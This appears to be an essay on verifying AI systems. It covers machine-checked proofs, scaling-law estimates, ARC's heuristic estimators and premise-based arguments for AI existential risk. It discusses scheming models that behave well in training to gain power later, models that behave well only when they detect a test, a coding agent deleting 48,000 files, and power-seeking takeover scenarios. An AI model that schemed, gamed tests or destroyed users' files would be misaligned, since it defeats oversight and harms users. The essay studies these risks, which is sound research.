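As AI makes proofs easy to produce, they will probably spread fastest where specifications are short. "This program never crashes" applies to any library, and a reader who understands it once understands it for all 239 test programs. "This program never deletes a file the user wanted to keep" needs a different specification for each program, and perhaps for each user. Growth in the number of verified programs is therefore a poor measure of how many of the properties people care about have been proved.

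### Proofs that nobody reads

In the 1970s Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a famous case against program verification. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Nobody would do this for thousands of tedious lines of proof about a payroll program, they said, so such proofs would never earn the same trust. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits the argument as engineers become newly enthusiastic about proofs, partly because AI agents now write programs that users don't understand and need some other reason to trust.

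Machine checking answers part of the old objection. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people wouldn't read such proofs, but a machine-checked proof doesn't need readers to be reliable. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate results. Nobody will read all of that, but the theorem fits in one sentence (no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2), and a mathematician can confirm in minutes that the Lean version means the same. When a program has a long specification, people still need to read and discuss the specification in the way De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.

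Whether it matters that nobody understands a proof depends on what the proof is for. Someone who opens a file with libexpat needs the no-crash theorem to be true but doesn't need to know why it is true. If the library changes, an AI can write a new proof, which removes most of the work that Klein and colleagues faced when they changed their kernel. But a theorem about how training shapes an AI system's goals would be useful mainly for explaining why the result holds, because researchers would have to judge whether it still applies to a training run that doesn't quite match its assumptions.

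Theoretical computer scientists are already worried about losing this knowledge. The organisers of STOC, one of their leading conferences, introduced experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference also makes all submissions public under their authors' names. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions, and by November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

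The count alone doesn't show how many authors fail to understand their own results, since AI also helps people who understand their subject write more. Most of these papers are also in prose, so reviewers have to check them for mistakes that Lean would catch. But the organisers could have asked for machine-checked proofs and instead asked for explanations, so they evidently think a conference needs more from its authors than correct theorems.

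### Ordinary code and trained networks

All of these proofs are about ordinary code, in which each instruction has a known purpose, and not about what a trained network will do. In a language model, that code is the program that multiplies and adds the network's parameters, and one could try to prove that it never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly. The proof would apply equally to a network that helps its user and one that wipes the user's disk, because both do the same kinds of arithmetic with different numbers. Researchers have proved properties of how some very small networks behave, but nobody has done anything similar for a large language model.

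An agent can do a great deal of damage through software that works as intended, by giving it commands the user would not have wanted. Claude Code, for example, did not need any software to crash in order to delete 48,000 files. Verified software can narrow an agent's options. A library without memory errors gives the agent one less way to break out of the part of the computer where it is supposed to stay, and a verified kernel enforces whatever permissions the user has set. But a coding agent needs permission to change and delete files to be useful, and how it uses that permission depends on its neural network.

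## Arguments between proof and intuition: estimates, scaling laws and heuristic arguments

Nobody has proved how a large language model will use the permissions its user gives it, so anyone who needs an answer has to measure and estimate. Physicists have long relied on arguments that are less rigorous than proofs, and have ways of checking them. Since 2022, a small group of alignment researchers has tried to write exact rules for one kind of informal argument, so that a computer could apply it to a neural network.

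### How physicists check an estimate

Physicists used infinitesimals, Fourier's methods and renormalisation for decades or even centuries before mathematicians proved that they worked. The forum essay *Why Study Physics?* points out that one could always construct cases where these tools gave nonsense, but physicists had a good sense of which cases to avoid. The eventual proofs covered roughly the cases a physicist would have expected.

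The computation needed to train a language model is easy to estimate in this style. The model processes text in pieces called tokens. For each token, it uses each of its *N* parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4*N* more. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations. Meta's LLaMA model of 2023 had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

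The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with earlier ones. If the network looks back over *T* tokens and represents each by *d* numbers, attention increases the computation by a fraction of about *T*/(12*d*). For LLaMA, *T* was 2,048 and *d* was 8,192, so the omission changes the answer by only 2%. Physicists also test formulas in extreme cases. As *T* grows without limit, so does the computation for attention, but 6*ND* stays the same, so the formula must fail when *T* is large enough. For a network of LLaMA's width, attention requires as much computation as everything else when *T* is about 100,000.

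Another check is to calculate the total from hours and hardware instead of parameters and tokens. Meta reported about 1.02 million hours of chip time, and each chip could do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At full speed that would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Large training runs typically achieve between a third and a half of full speed, which gives roughly 4 to 6 × 10²³. Because this calculation doesn't use the number of tokens, a misplaced zero in that number would make the two estimates differ roughly tenfold.

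Even together, these checks don't certify an estimate. *Why Study Physics?* concedes that when somebody disputes an estimate, the only real answer is to do the slower, more careful calculation. One commenter wondered, much as Jaffe and Quinn had, whether the methods work only because experiments eventually catch the mistakes. The author replied that nobody could have found anything as useful as Fourier's methods by guessing, and that physicists have reasoned successfully in the same style about biology and economics. But people can check many answers in those fields too, whereas they can't check an estimate that an AI system will cause a catastrophe once in a billion uses.

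### Many weak arguments

Physicists often believe a result because several imperfect arguments agree on it. A forum debate compared this use of many weak arguments with reliance on one relatively strong argument, such as a long deduction. An advocate of weak arguments cited quantum field theory, which has given physicists extremely accurate predictions and true statements that mathematicians still could not prove decades later. A critic replied that mathematicians also guess true statements long before they can prove them. The advocate agreed, citing the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures that grew out of many separate facts about numbers, but thought most mathematicians rely far more on deduction.

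A deduction with ten steps, each 95% likely to be right, has only about a 60% chance of being right throughout. Several weak arguments together can support a claim more strongly than that if their errors are independent. If a type of argument favours a claim 60% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, one such argument in favour doubles the odds that the claim is true. Five independent ones multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which raises a 50% chance to 97%.

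Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five share a flaw that makes them favour the claim whether or not it is true. If the claim is true, the chance that all five favour it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵, or 17.0%. If it is false, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵, or 10.2%. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.7, which raises a 50% chance to 62%. A single argument with the same possible flaw would have raised it to 63%, so the other four add nothing. Five weak arguments without the flaw would seldom all favour even a true claim, so perfect agreement is partly a sign of the shared flaw.

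If a model has passed five safety tests but may have recognised all of them as tests, a sixth test of the same kind would add very little evidence of safety, however carefully it was designed. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour under test would be much more useful.

### A scaling law and its correction

Because *C* = 6*ND*, a developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model only by using less text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the theoretical physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues looked for the best balance between the two. They trained many models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and found that prediction error fell along smooth curves. From these curves they inferred that the best model size grows roughly as *C*^0.73. By this estimate, a developer with 100 times as much computing should make the model about 29 times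 larger but use only 3.5 times as much text.

They also extended two of their own trends until the trends contradicted each other, at around a trillion parameters, and concluded that the law had to fail before that point. In the meantime, developers who scaled up as the law recommended built the best language models of the next two years, including OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

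Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways. They followed models of fixed sizes through training and noted which did best for each amount of computing. They fixed the amount of computing and varied the size. And they fitted a formula for the error,

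*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *E* is the error that remains however large the model and its data, because text is partly unpredictable. The three exponents were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. If the exponent is 0.5, then 100 times as much computing calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much computing as Gopher and beat it on most tests.

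The three methods shared some training runs, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later reconstructed some of the data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted it badly. Their own fit gave an exponent of about 0.51, closer to the results of the other two methods.

It took longer to find out why the 2020 exponent was too high. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule on which Kaplan's team had reduced the size of training steps. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the old result, removed possible causes one at a time, and found that this schedule mattered little. They concluded that the exponent was too high because Kaplan's team had omitted the computing cost of the network's last layer, used a warm-up period too long for small models, and not adjusted training settings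 to each model's size. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024) traced much of the gap between the two teams' exponents to Kaplan's parameter count, which left out the table that turns each token into a list of numbers.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network with four layers and a width of 256 has 13 million parameters in this table and 3 million elsewhere. One with eight layers and a width of 512 has 26 million in the table and 25 million elsewhere. The total rises by a factor of 3.2, so if parameters and text should grow equally, the text should also grow by 3.2. But someone who ignores the table will count eight times as many parameters and 8 × 3.2, or about 25, times as much computing. Since 25^0.64 is about 8, they will report an exponent of 0.64 instead of 0.5. Kaplan's team had left out a term that was large in many of the models they measured, though it was negligible in the models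 they wanted to predict. In LLaMA, such tables hold less than 1% of the parameters.

A proof could have helped with one part of this. At the best balance, moving a little computing from parameters to text gains nothing, which requires α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. Substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* then proves that the best *N* grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)). This theorem about the formula gives neither the values of α and β nor any reason to think that real networks follow the formula. A proof checker would have found nothing wrong with the omission of a table. One can also prove that the omission distorts the exponent for small models, but somebody first had to suspect it. People found the error by training more models, and meanwhile developers wasted a lot of computing. Finding an error this late is acceptable when estimating the best model size, but it would not be when estimating how often a system causes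 a disaster.

### Presuming independence

A common step in such reasoning is to treat two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, as Garrabrant's imaginary scientist did with the digits of numbers in different bases. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, tried to make this step exact in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022).

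Suppose two filters screen an assistant's commands, and each misses a dangerous command with probability 10⁻⁴. With no other information, we would estimate that both miss the same command with probability 10⁻⁸. We then learn that both filters read only the first thousand characters, and that one dangerous command in 20,000 hides its harmful part after that. Both filters miss all of these, so the probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 5,000 times the original estimate. New information can undermine a reasonable heuristic argument in this way, but not a correct proof.

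Number theorists have revised estimates in this way for a century. Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number near *n* is prime with probability about 1/ln *n*, so if *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs below a million. But when *n* is odd, *n* + 2 is odd too. The probability that neither is divisible by 2 is therefore 1/2 instead of the 1/4 that independence would give, which doubles the estimate to 12,500. The probability that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3 instead of 4/9, which reduces the estimate by a quarter to about 9,400. Correcting for every larger prime in the same way gives about 8,250. The true number is 8,169. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this method in 1923 without a proof.

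Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted an algorithm that would do this for any exactly described quantity. They called it a *heuristic estimator*. It would take the description and a list of arguments and return a number. Given no arguments about a connection, it would assume there was none, then revise the number as people added arguments. Its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts, and its estimates should be consistent with any proof among the arguments. It should also be hard to mislead with a selective list of arguments, since someone could truthfully mention every connection that makes a system look safe and none that makes it look dangerous. They found no general algorithm that met all these requirements and left the problem open.

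The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that many heuristic arguments will turn out to be wrong. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the belief behind the work as a no-coincidence principle. Under this principle, when a careful heuristic estimate fails badly, there is a structural reason that someone could in principle state as a further argument.

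### Proofs about very small networks

A proof has to allow for the worst case, because it can't simply assume that things are unrelated. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues measured the effect of this requirement. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick out the largest number in a short list. The main version used lists of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, such lists, so running a network on all of them proves how accurate it is. They defined the length of a proof as the amount of computing needed to check it.

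That proof gives the exact accuracy, but every extra number in the list makes it at least 64 times longer. Shorter proofs need some understanding of the network. These networks worked mainly by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that got the most. A proof can use this by sorting the lists into at most 64³ (about 262,000) groups, by their largest number, their last number and the largest of the rest, and then finding the worst case in each group. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and bound the resulting error.

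Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and compared them on the trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, even though the networks' actual accuracy was the same. A more faithful account of how a network worked allowed a tighter guarantee, so the researchers could use the proofs to measure how good an explanation was.

The main obstacle was noise. The tables of numbers inside a trained network consist of a clear pattern plus many small irregularities with no apparent pattern. Suppose 100 of these irregularities each change a result by 0.01, up or down. A proof that uses only their size must allow for all of them changing the result in the harmful direction, a total error of 1. If their directions are unrelated, the total will typically be about √100 × 0.01, or 0.1. When the output of one noisy step feeds into another, the allowances compound, and the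 guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues followed this up in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, which makes 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof method ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The explanations in earlier papers had seemed convincing, but the researchers could get no useful guarantee from them. Attempting a proof therefore exposed gaps in the informal explanations, which is a real benefit. However, a threefold speedup over checking 14,400 inputs is of little use for certifying a language model.

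A heuristic estimator would treat the irregularities as unrelated and put the error at about 0.1. This takes much less work than a proof, and the estimate is usually closer to the true error than a proven bound. But it is wrong in the case a proof covers, when training or an attacker has made the irregularities reinforce each other without anyone noticing.

### Failures too rare to sample

When a model passes every trial, the rule of three bounds its failure rate only at about three divided by the number of trials, so much rarer faults could remain. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how a heuristic estimate might do better. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds once in a million times. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Observing this would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about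 three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately. Developers could then train the model to reduce the combined estimate, even if they had never seen it fail. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent, so someone has to look inside the system for a shared cause.

In 2025 ARC organised its research around a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. The conjecture is that for every type of network there is a *mechanistic* estimator that is at least as accurate as random sampling for about the same amount of computing. The estimator is allowed to use a short explanation of the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimator works from how the network computes its output and does not rely on the assumption that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour.

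The 2026 account includes an example from arithmetic. Each number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. If someone tries 100 numbers and their values add up to 10, sampling gives an estimate of 10/100, or 0.1. A mechanistic estimate rests on the presumption that the untested values cancel out, so it is 10/2³⁰, which is almost zero and much closer to the truth. When the account appeared in June, nobody had proved that the values cancel as thoroughly as independent coin tosses would, though this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

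Under this rule, good results alone, however many, cannot justify an estimate that a network behaves well everywhere. The estimate must be based on an explanation of why the network behaves well. This looks perverse when the network really does behave well everywhere, but it guards against networks that behave well only when they detect a test. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training by recording each piece of structure as it appears in the network.

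One might doubt that any automatic search could identify when to merge separate facts, such as "apples fall" and "pears fall", into one theory. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* replies that someone who had never seen networks learn could have raised the same objection to training. This is a reason not to dismiss the search, but training has a clear score to improve, and ARC doesn't yet have an equally clear score for explanations.

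### ARC's results so far

ARC's early experiments used small trained language models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reports that methods that use the network's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. However, the method closest to ARC's ideas did worse than a form of sampling that searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for having searched. The team then turned to networks with random parameters, which have no learned structure to explain. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, with the steps of training still to be handled.

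Work on the base case has gone fairly well. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of a given random network over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network. Their algorithm passes a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary is made up of *cumulants*, which are averages, covariances and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm drops the higher cumulants, which is the kind of approximation physicists make, and it becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

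They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently wide network and a demanding enough accuracy, the best version of the algorithm needs less computing than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The theorem assumes polynomial functions between the layers, though the experiments used others. The guarantee holds on average over random networks, so the algorithm could still be badly wrong about a particular one. Working on the proof led the team to two adjustments to the algorithm, without which the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

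In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions fell behind. The algorithm did especially well on rare events. With enough computing for about 5,700 samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30% for events 100 times rarer.

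*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several other random problems, including estimating the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy a random set of logical conditions. None of these problems has learned parameters either.

Depth is a serious difficulty, since large language models have many layers. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms and said it strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling. The networks in the first full round were 256 units wide and had 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then made the networks four times wider and half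 as deep to give cumulant-based methods a better chance. Better algorithms may exist, but the first round is evidence against ARC's expectation for deep networks.

ARC reported a clearer failure on 4 December 2026. It had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than random sampling. The squared error of random sampling falls as 1/*n* after *n* samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, whereas the mechanistic estimator's squared errors would have a finite sum. This would have been very convenient, because people can tell a computer to search for estimators with a finite sum, but not for "mechanistic" ones while the word has no exact definition.

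Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, describe a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found and that they verified in Lean. It refutes only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator queries its input, but they consider the main conjecture very likely false as well. A finite sum also doesn't guarantee that an estimator is mechanistic, because some improved forms of sampling achieve one. Neither problem refutes the matching sampling principle, which requires only that estimators do as well as sampling.

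The work took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call it a strategic mistake because they could have predicted at the time that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a precisely stated problem. They have since put more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure. AI is much less help with deciding what "mechanistic" should mean.

Nobody has yet shown that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on a fully trained network of any interesting size. Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run ARC, thinks everything a network does very likely has a good explanation. In *Returning to ARC* he gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that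 ARC will know within six to twelve months.

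## Informal arguments about AI risk put into premises

The best-known arguments that advanced AI is dangerous are about systems nobody has built yet, and people usually make them in essays, dialogues and analogies. Philosophers examine such an argument by writing it out as numbered premises and a conclusion. The argument is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to say which premise is false.

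### Chalmers's request

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises. He had already broken an older argument into premises in *The Singularity*. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. Chalmers made separate premises of the step from human-level AI to somewhat better AI and the step from there to vastly better AI.

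Putting Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into premises made it easier to attack. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable, capability doubles about every seven generations without end. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never reaches 22%. Good's reasoning is consistent with both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion.

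Yudkowsky answered Chalmers's request with lists of relevant considerations, in which Chalmers could find no central chain of reasoning. Yudkowsky has explained elsewhere that people get stuck at different points, so he doesn't think there is one main argument to give them. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, did supply premises, but warned that the real case "isn't a crisp deductive argument" and rests on many lines of evidence. His version concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI that can reason about the hard sciences about as well as humans:

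1. Such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. They won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will soon make them capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
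5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

Bensinger presents the first three premises as "strong defaults" unless there is a breakthrough. If each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is 73%. At 80% each, it is 51%, too low to count as "very likely". Bensinger foresaw this objection and offered to define a strong default as one strong enough for the conclusion to follow. That makes the argument valid, but a critic can then deny that the defaults are that strong.

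A reader of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* found its central term, "par-human", ambiguous. It could mean matching an average person, a genius, or all of humanity. As a test, Bensinger suggested asking whether the AI can match smart humans across all the work scientists do in some hard science.

An ambiguous word can also make an invalid argument look valid. Müller and Cannon (2022), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument that combines the claim that AI will far exceed human intelligence with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They find the first claim plausible only for general intelligence and the second only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If they are right, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and its conclusion doesn't follow. A defender could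 answer that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims, because a machine can be very good at science and engineering without ever questioning its goals. The argument then needs this substantive claim about minds, which the ambiguity of "intelligence" had obscured.

A year before Chalmers asked, Grace had set out her own version in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), in order to list its weaknesses. The argument starts from the claim that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. One of her tests was to apply the same reasoning to corporations, which can do far more than any individual and don't share all our goals, but have not destroyed humanity. Anyone who still accepts the argument for AI has to explain what makes AI different from corporations.

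### Six premises and a number

The most detailed version, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), came before Chalmers's request. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He gives each of six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier premises are true.

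| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
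| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". With the highest values he tried for each premise, it came to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Progress since 2021 has made the first premise much more probable, but that alone can't explain the rise, because even at 100%, with the other figures unchanged, the product would be only about 8%.

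Stating the premises helps people see where they disagree. One reviewer accepted much of the report but thought people were more likely to correct the failures in time, which gave a much lower overall probability. Even with the premises stated, the reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares).

### Long chains

Soares objected that splitting an event into many steps tends to make it look improbable. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. With an even chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute that forecast, but a candidate who survives three stages has probably shown strengths that will help with the next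 three, so the chance of surviving each stage should rise along the way.

The same mistake could halve Carlsmith's figure. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. The third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70% if it is hard, and 10%, 40% and 10% if it is easy. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, as in the table, and their product is 10.4%. But the probability that all three hold is 44.1% if control is hard and 0.4% if it is easy, which averages about 22%. Multiplying this by the probabilities of the other three premises gives 11% instead of 5%.

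The error arises only if someone uses the plain averages. Carlsmith asked for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones. A world where the third premise is true is probably a hard one, so he should have raised the later figures to account for that. People find this difficult to do by intuition. Carlsmith added an appendix about the problem, in which he restated the argument with only three premises and again got about 5%. This is some evidence that the number of steps wasn't responsible for the result, though he made both estimates himself and knew the first answer when he made the second.

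Splitting an argument into premises can also make the risk look too high, because slightly underestimating each way humanity might survive can produce a large overestimate of the danger. Hawthorne and two co-authors use just two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will destroy humanity if they do. They then classify the ways humanity might survive by which premise fails. Suppose there are four ways to survive, and each has a 10% chance of working if the others fail. The chance of disaster is then 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each has a 30% chance, the chance of disaster is 24%.

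Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from craters and orbits. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or an established theory for calculating their probability, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the published figures only express how people feel. A good record in forecasting elections doesn't show that someone can forecast an event unlike any before it. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median forecaster with an excellent record put it at 0.38%, a gap that months of discussion barely narrowed.

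Carlsmith answers that our actions are often bets about the future, even if we never state a forecast. A government that ignores a risk is acting as if the risk were small. That is a good reason to think about probabilities, but it doesn't make Carlsmith's 5% estimate accurate. His report can show a reader who assumed the risk was zero that this assumption requires great confidence that at least one premise is false. But a minister who would spend £1 billion to address a 5% risk, and not a 2% risk, can't use the report to decide.

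### Counting schemers

Jonathan Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (2023) is another answer to Chalmers, and its central step is a counting argument. Erhardt represents an AI's goals as a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome. He claims that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, because pursuing them would use up resources that people need. He then assumes that if most are hostile, an unreliable process for choosing one will probably choose a hostile one. He argues that training is such a process, so it will probably produce a hostile AI.

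An unreliable process needn't be random. A poor archer seldom hits the centre of the target, but most of the arrows land close to it, even though nearly all the places an arrow could land are far away. Likewise, almost every possible string of characters would fail to run as a program, but we can't infer from this how often a programmer's code will crash. To conclude that an outcome is probable because most possible outcomes are like it, we need to know how the process distributes its errors.

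Carlsmith made a more careful counting argument in a 2023 report on *scheming*, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since scoring well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal, whereas a model that scores well because it wants to do what its trainers intended needs a fairly specific one. In this sense there are more possible schemers than honest models with high scores, so training might be expected to find a schemer. Carlsmith argued only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, without relying on a strict count, and that the possibility therefore deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for capable, goal-directed models trained by ordinary methods.

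Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no rule for strings of ten bits, and training covers 900 of the 1,024 possible strings. The other 124 can have any combination of answers, so 2¹²⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁷, rules fit the training data perfectly. Only 125 of those rules make at most one mistake on the remaining strings. By counting, we should expect a trained network to do no better than a coin toss on those strings. But networks often do very well on data they haven't seen. The method therefore fails Tao's test of whether an argument would also prove something false. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting gives no evidence for scheming, and put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

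Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that they should have counted parameter settings, because those are what training adjusts. Far more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. Similarly, if a computer program has *n* bits but only *k* of them fix its behaviour, the other *n* − *k* can take any values, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs behave the same way. These make up 2⁻ᵏ of all *n*-bit programs, and a behaviour that needs one bit fewer has twice the share. By this count, simple general rules have a larger share than long lists of memorised answers, so the argument no longer predicts that networks never generalise. Experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues in 2020 gave the idea some support. In small networks, the rules that training often found were mostly those that random parameters would often produce.

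The disagreement is therefore about a *measure*, a way of assigning a weight to each possible network. One measure gives equal weight to every rule a network could learn, and another gives equal weight to every parameter setting. Suppose that 2²⁰ (about a million) long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, and that each extra bit needed to specify a model halves its weight. If each schemer takes 15 more bits to specify than an honest model, schemers outweigh honest models by 2²⁰ to 2¹⁵, or 32 to 1. If each takes 25 more bits, honest models outweigh schemers by 32 to 1. A difference of ten bits reverses the answer, and nobody knows the number of goals or the number of extra bits.

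A critic can inflate an ordinary count by splitting "make paperclips" into 1,024 goals, one for each colour of paperclip, much as Thorstad's Dreamland split one outcome into eight. Weighting by simplicity prevents this, because naming one colour out of 1,024 takes ten more bits, so the 1,024 goals together weigh only as much as the original one. But real training starts from a particular network and changes it in small steps, so it might reach an honest model first and stay there. Carlsmith's weaker argument also needs some measure to show that "substantial weight" means 25% rather than 0.1%. His count is therefore a good reason to test for scheming, but it doesn't show that scheming is likely.

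### What an analogy can establish

Erhardt supports the claim that training is unreliable with an analogy to evolution, which is also prominent in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but passing on genes is not what people want most. People evolved to like sweet food because sugar used to be scarce and useful, and they later invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to be helpful could likewise come to want things that only resembled helpfulness during training, and pursue them in ways its developers would hate.

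Pope had criticised this comparison before the book appeared. Evolution selected genes that set up a brain, which learns from its own internal rewards. Evolution had no direct control over what any particular person learned. Developers, by contrast, repeatedly adjust the network itself in response to what it does. Training is closer to learning during one person's life, and people often come to value things that were rewarding when they were young.

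One reply is that the mismatch also occurs within a lifetime. Most people don't want to spend their lives having the reward centres of their brains stimulated, and many refuse drugs that would do something similar. Rewards shaped their values without becoming what they value. This is a good answer to the claim that training simply makes its target the learner's goal. But it also weakens the comparison with evolution, because the defender now relies on a different case, whose results are usually much less alarming.

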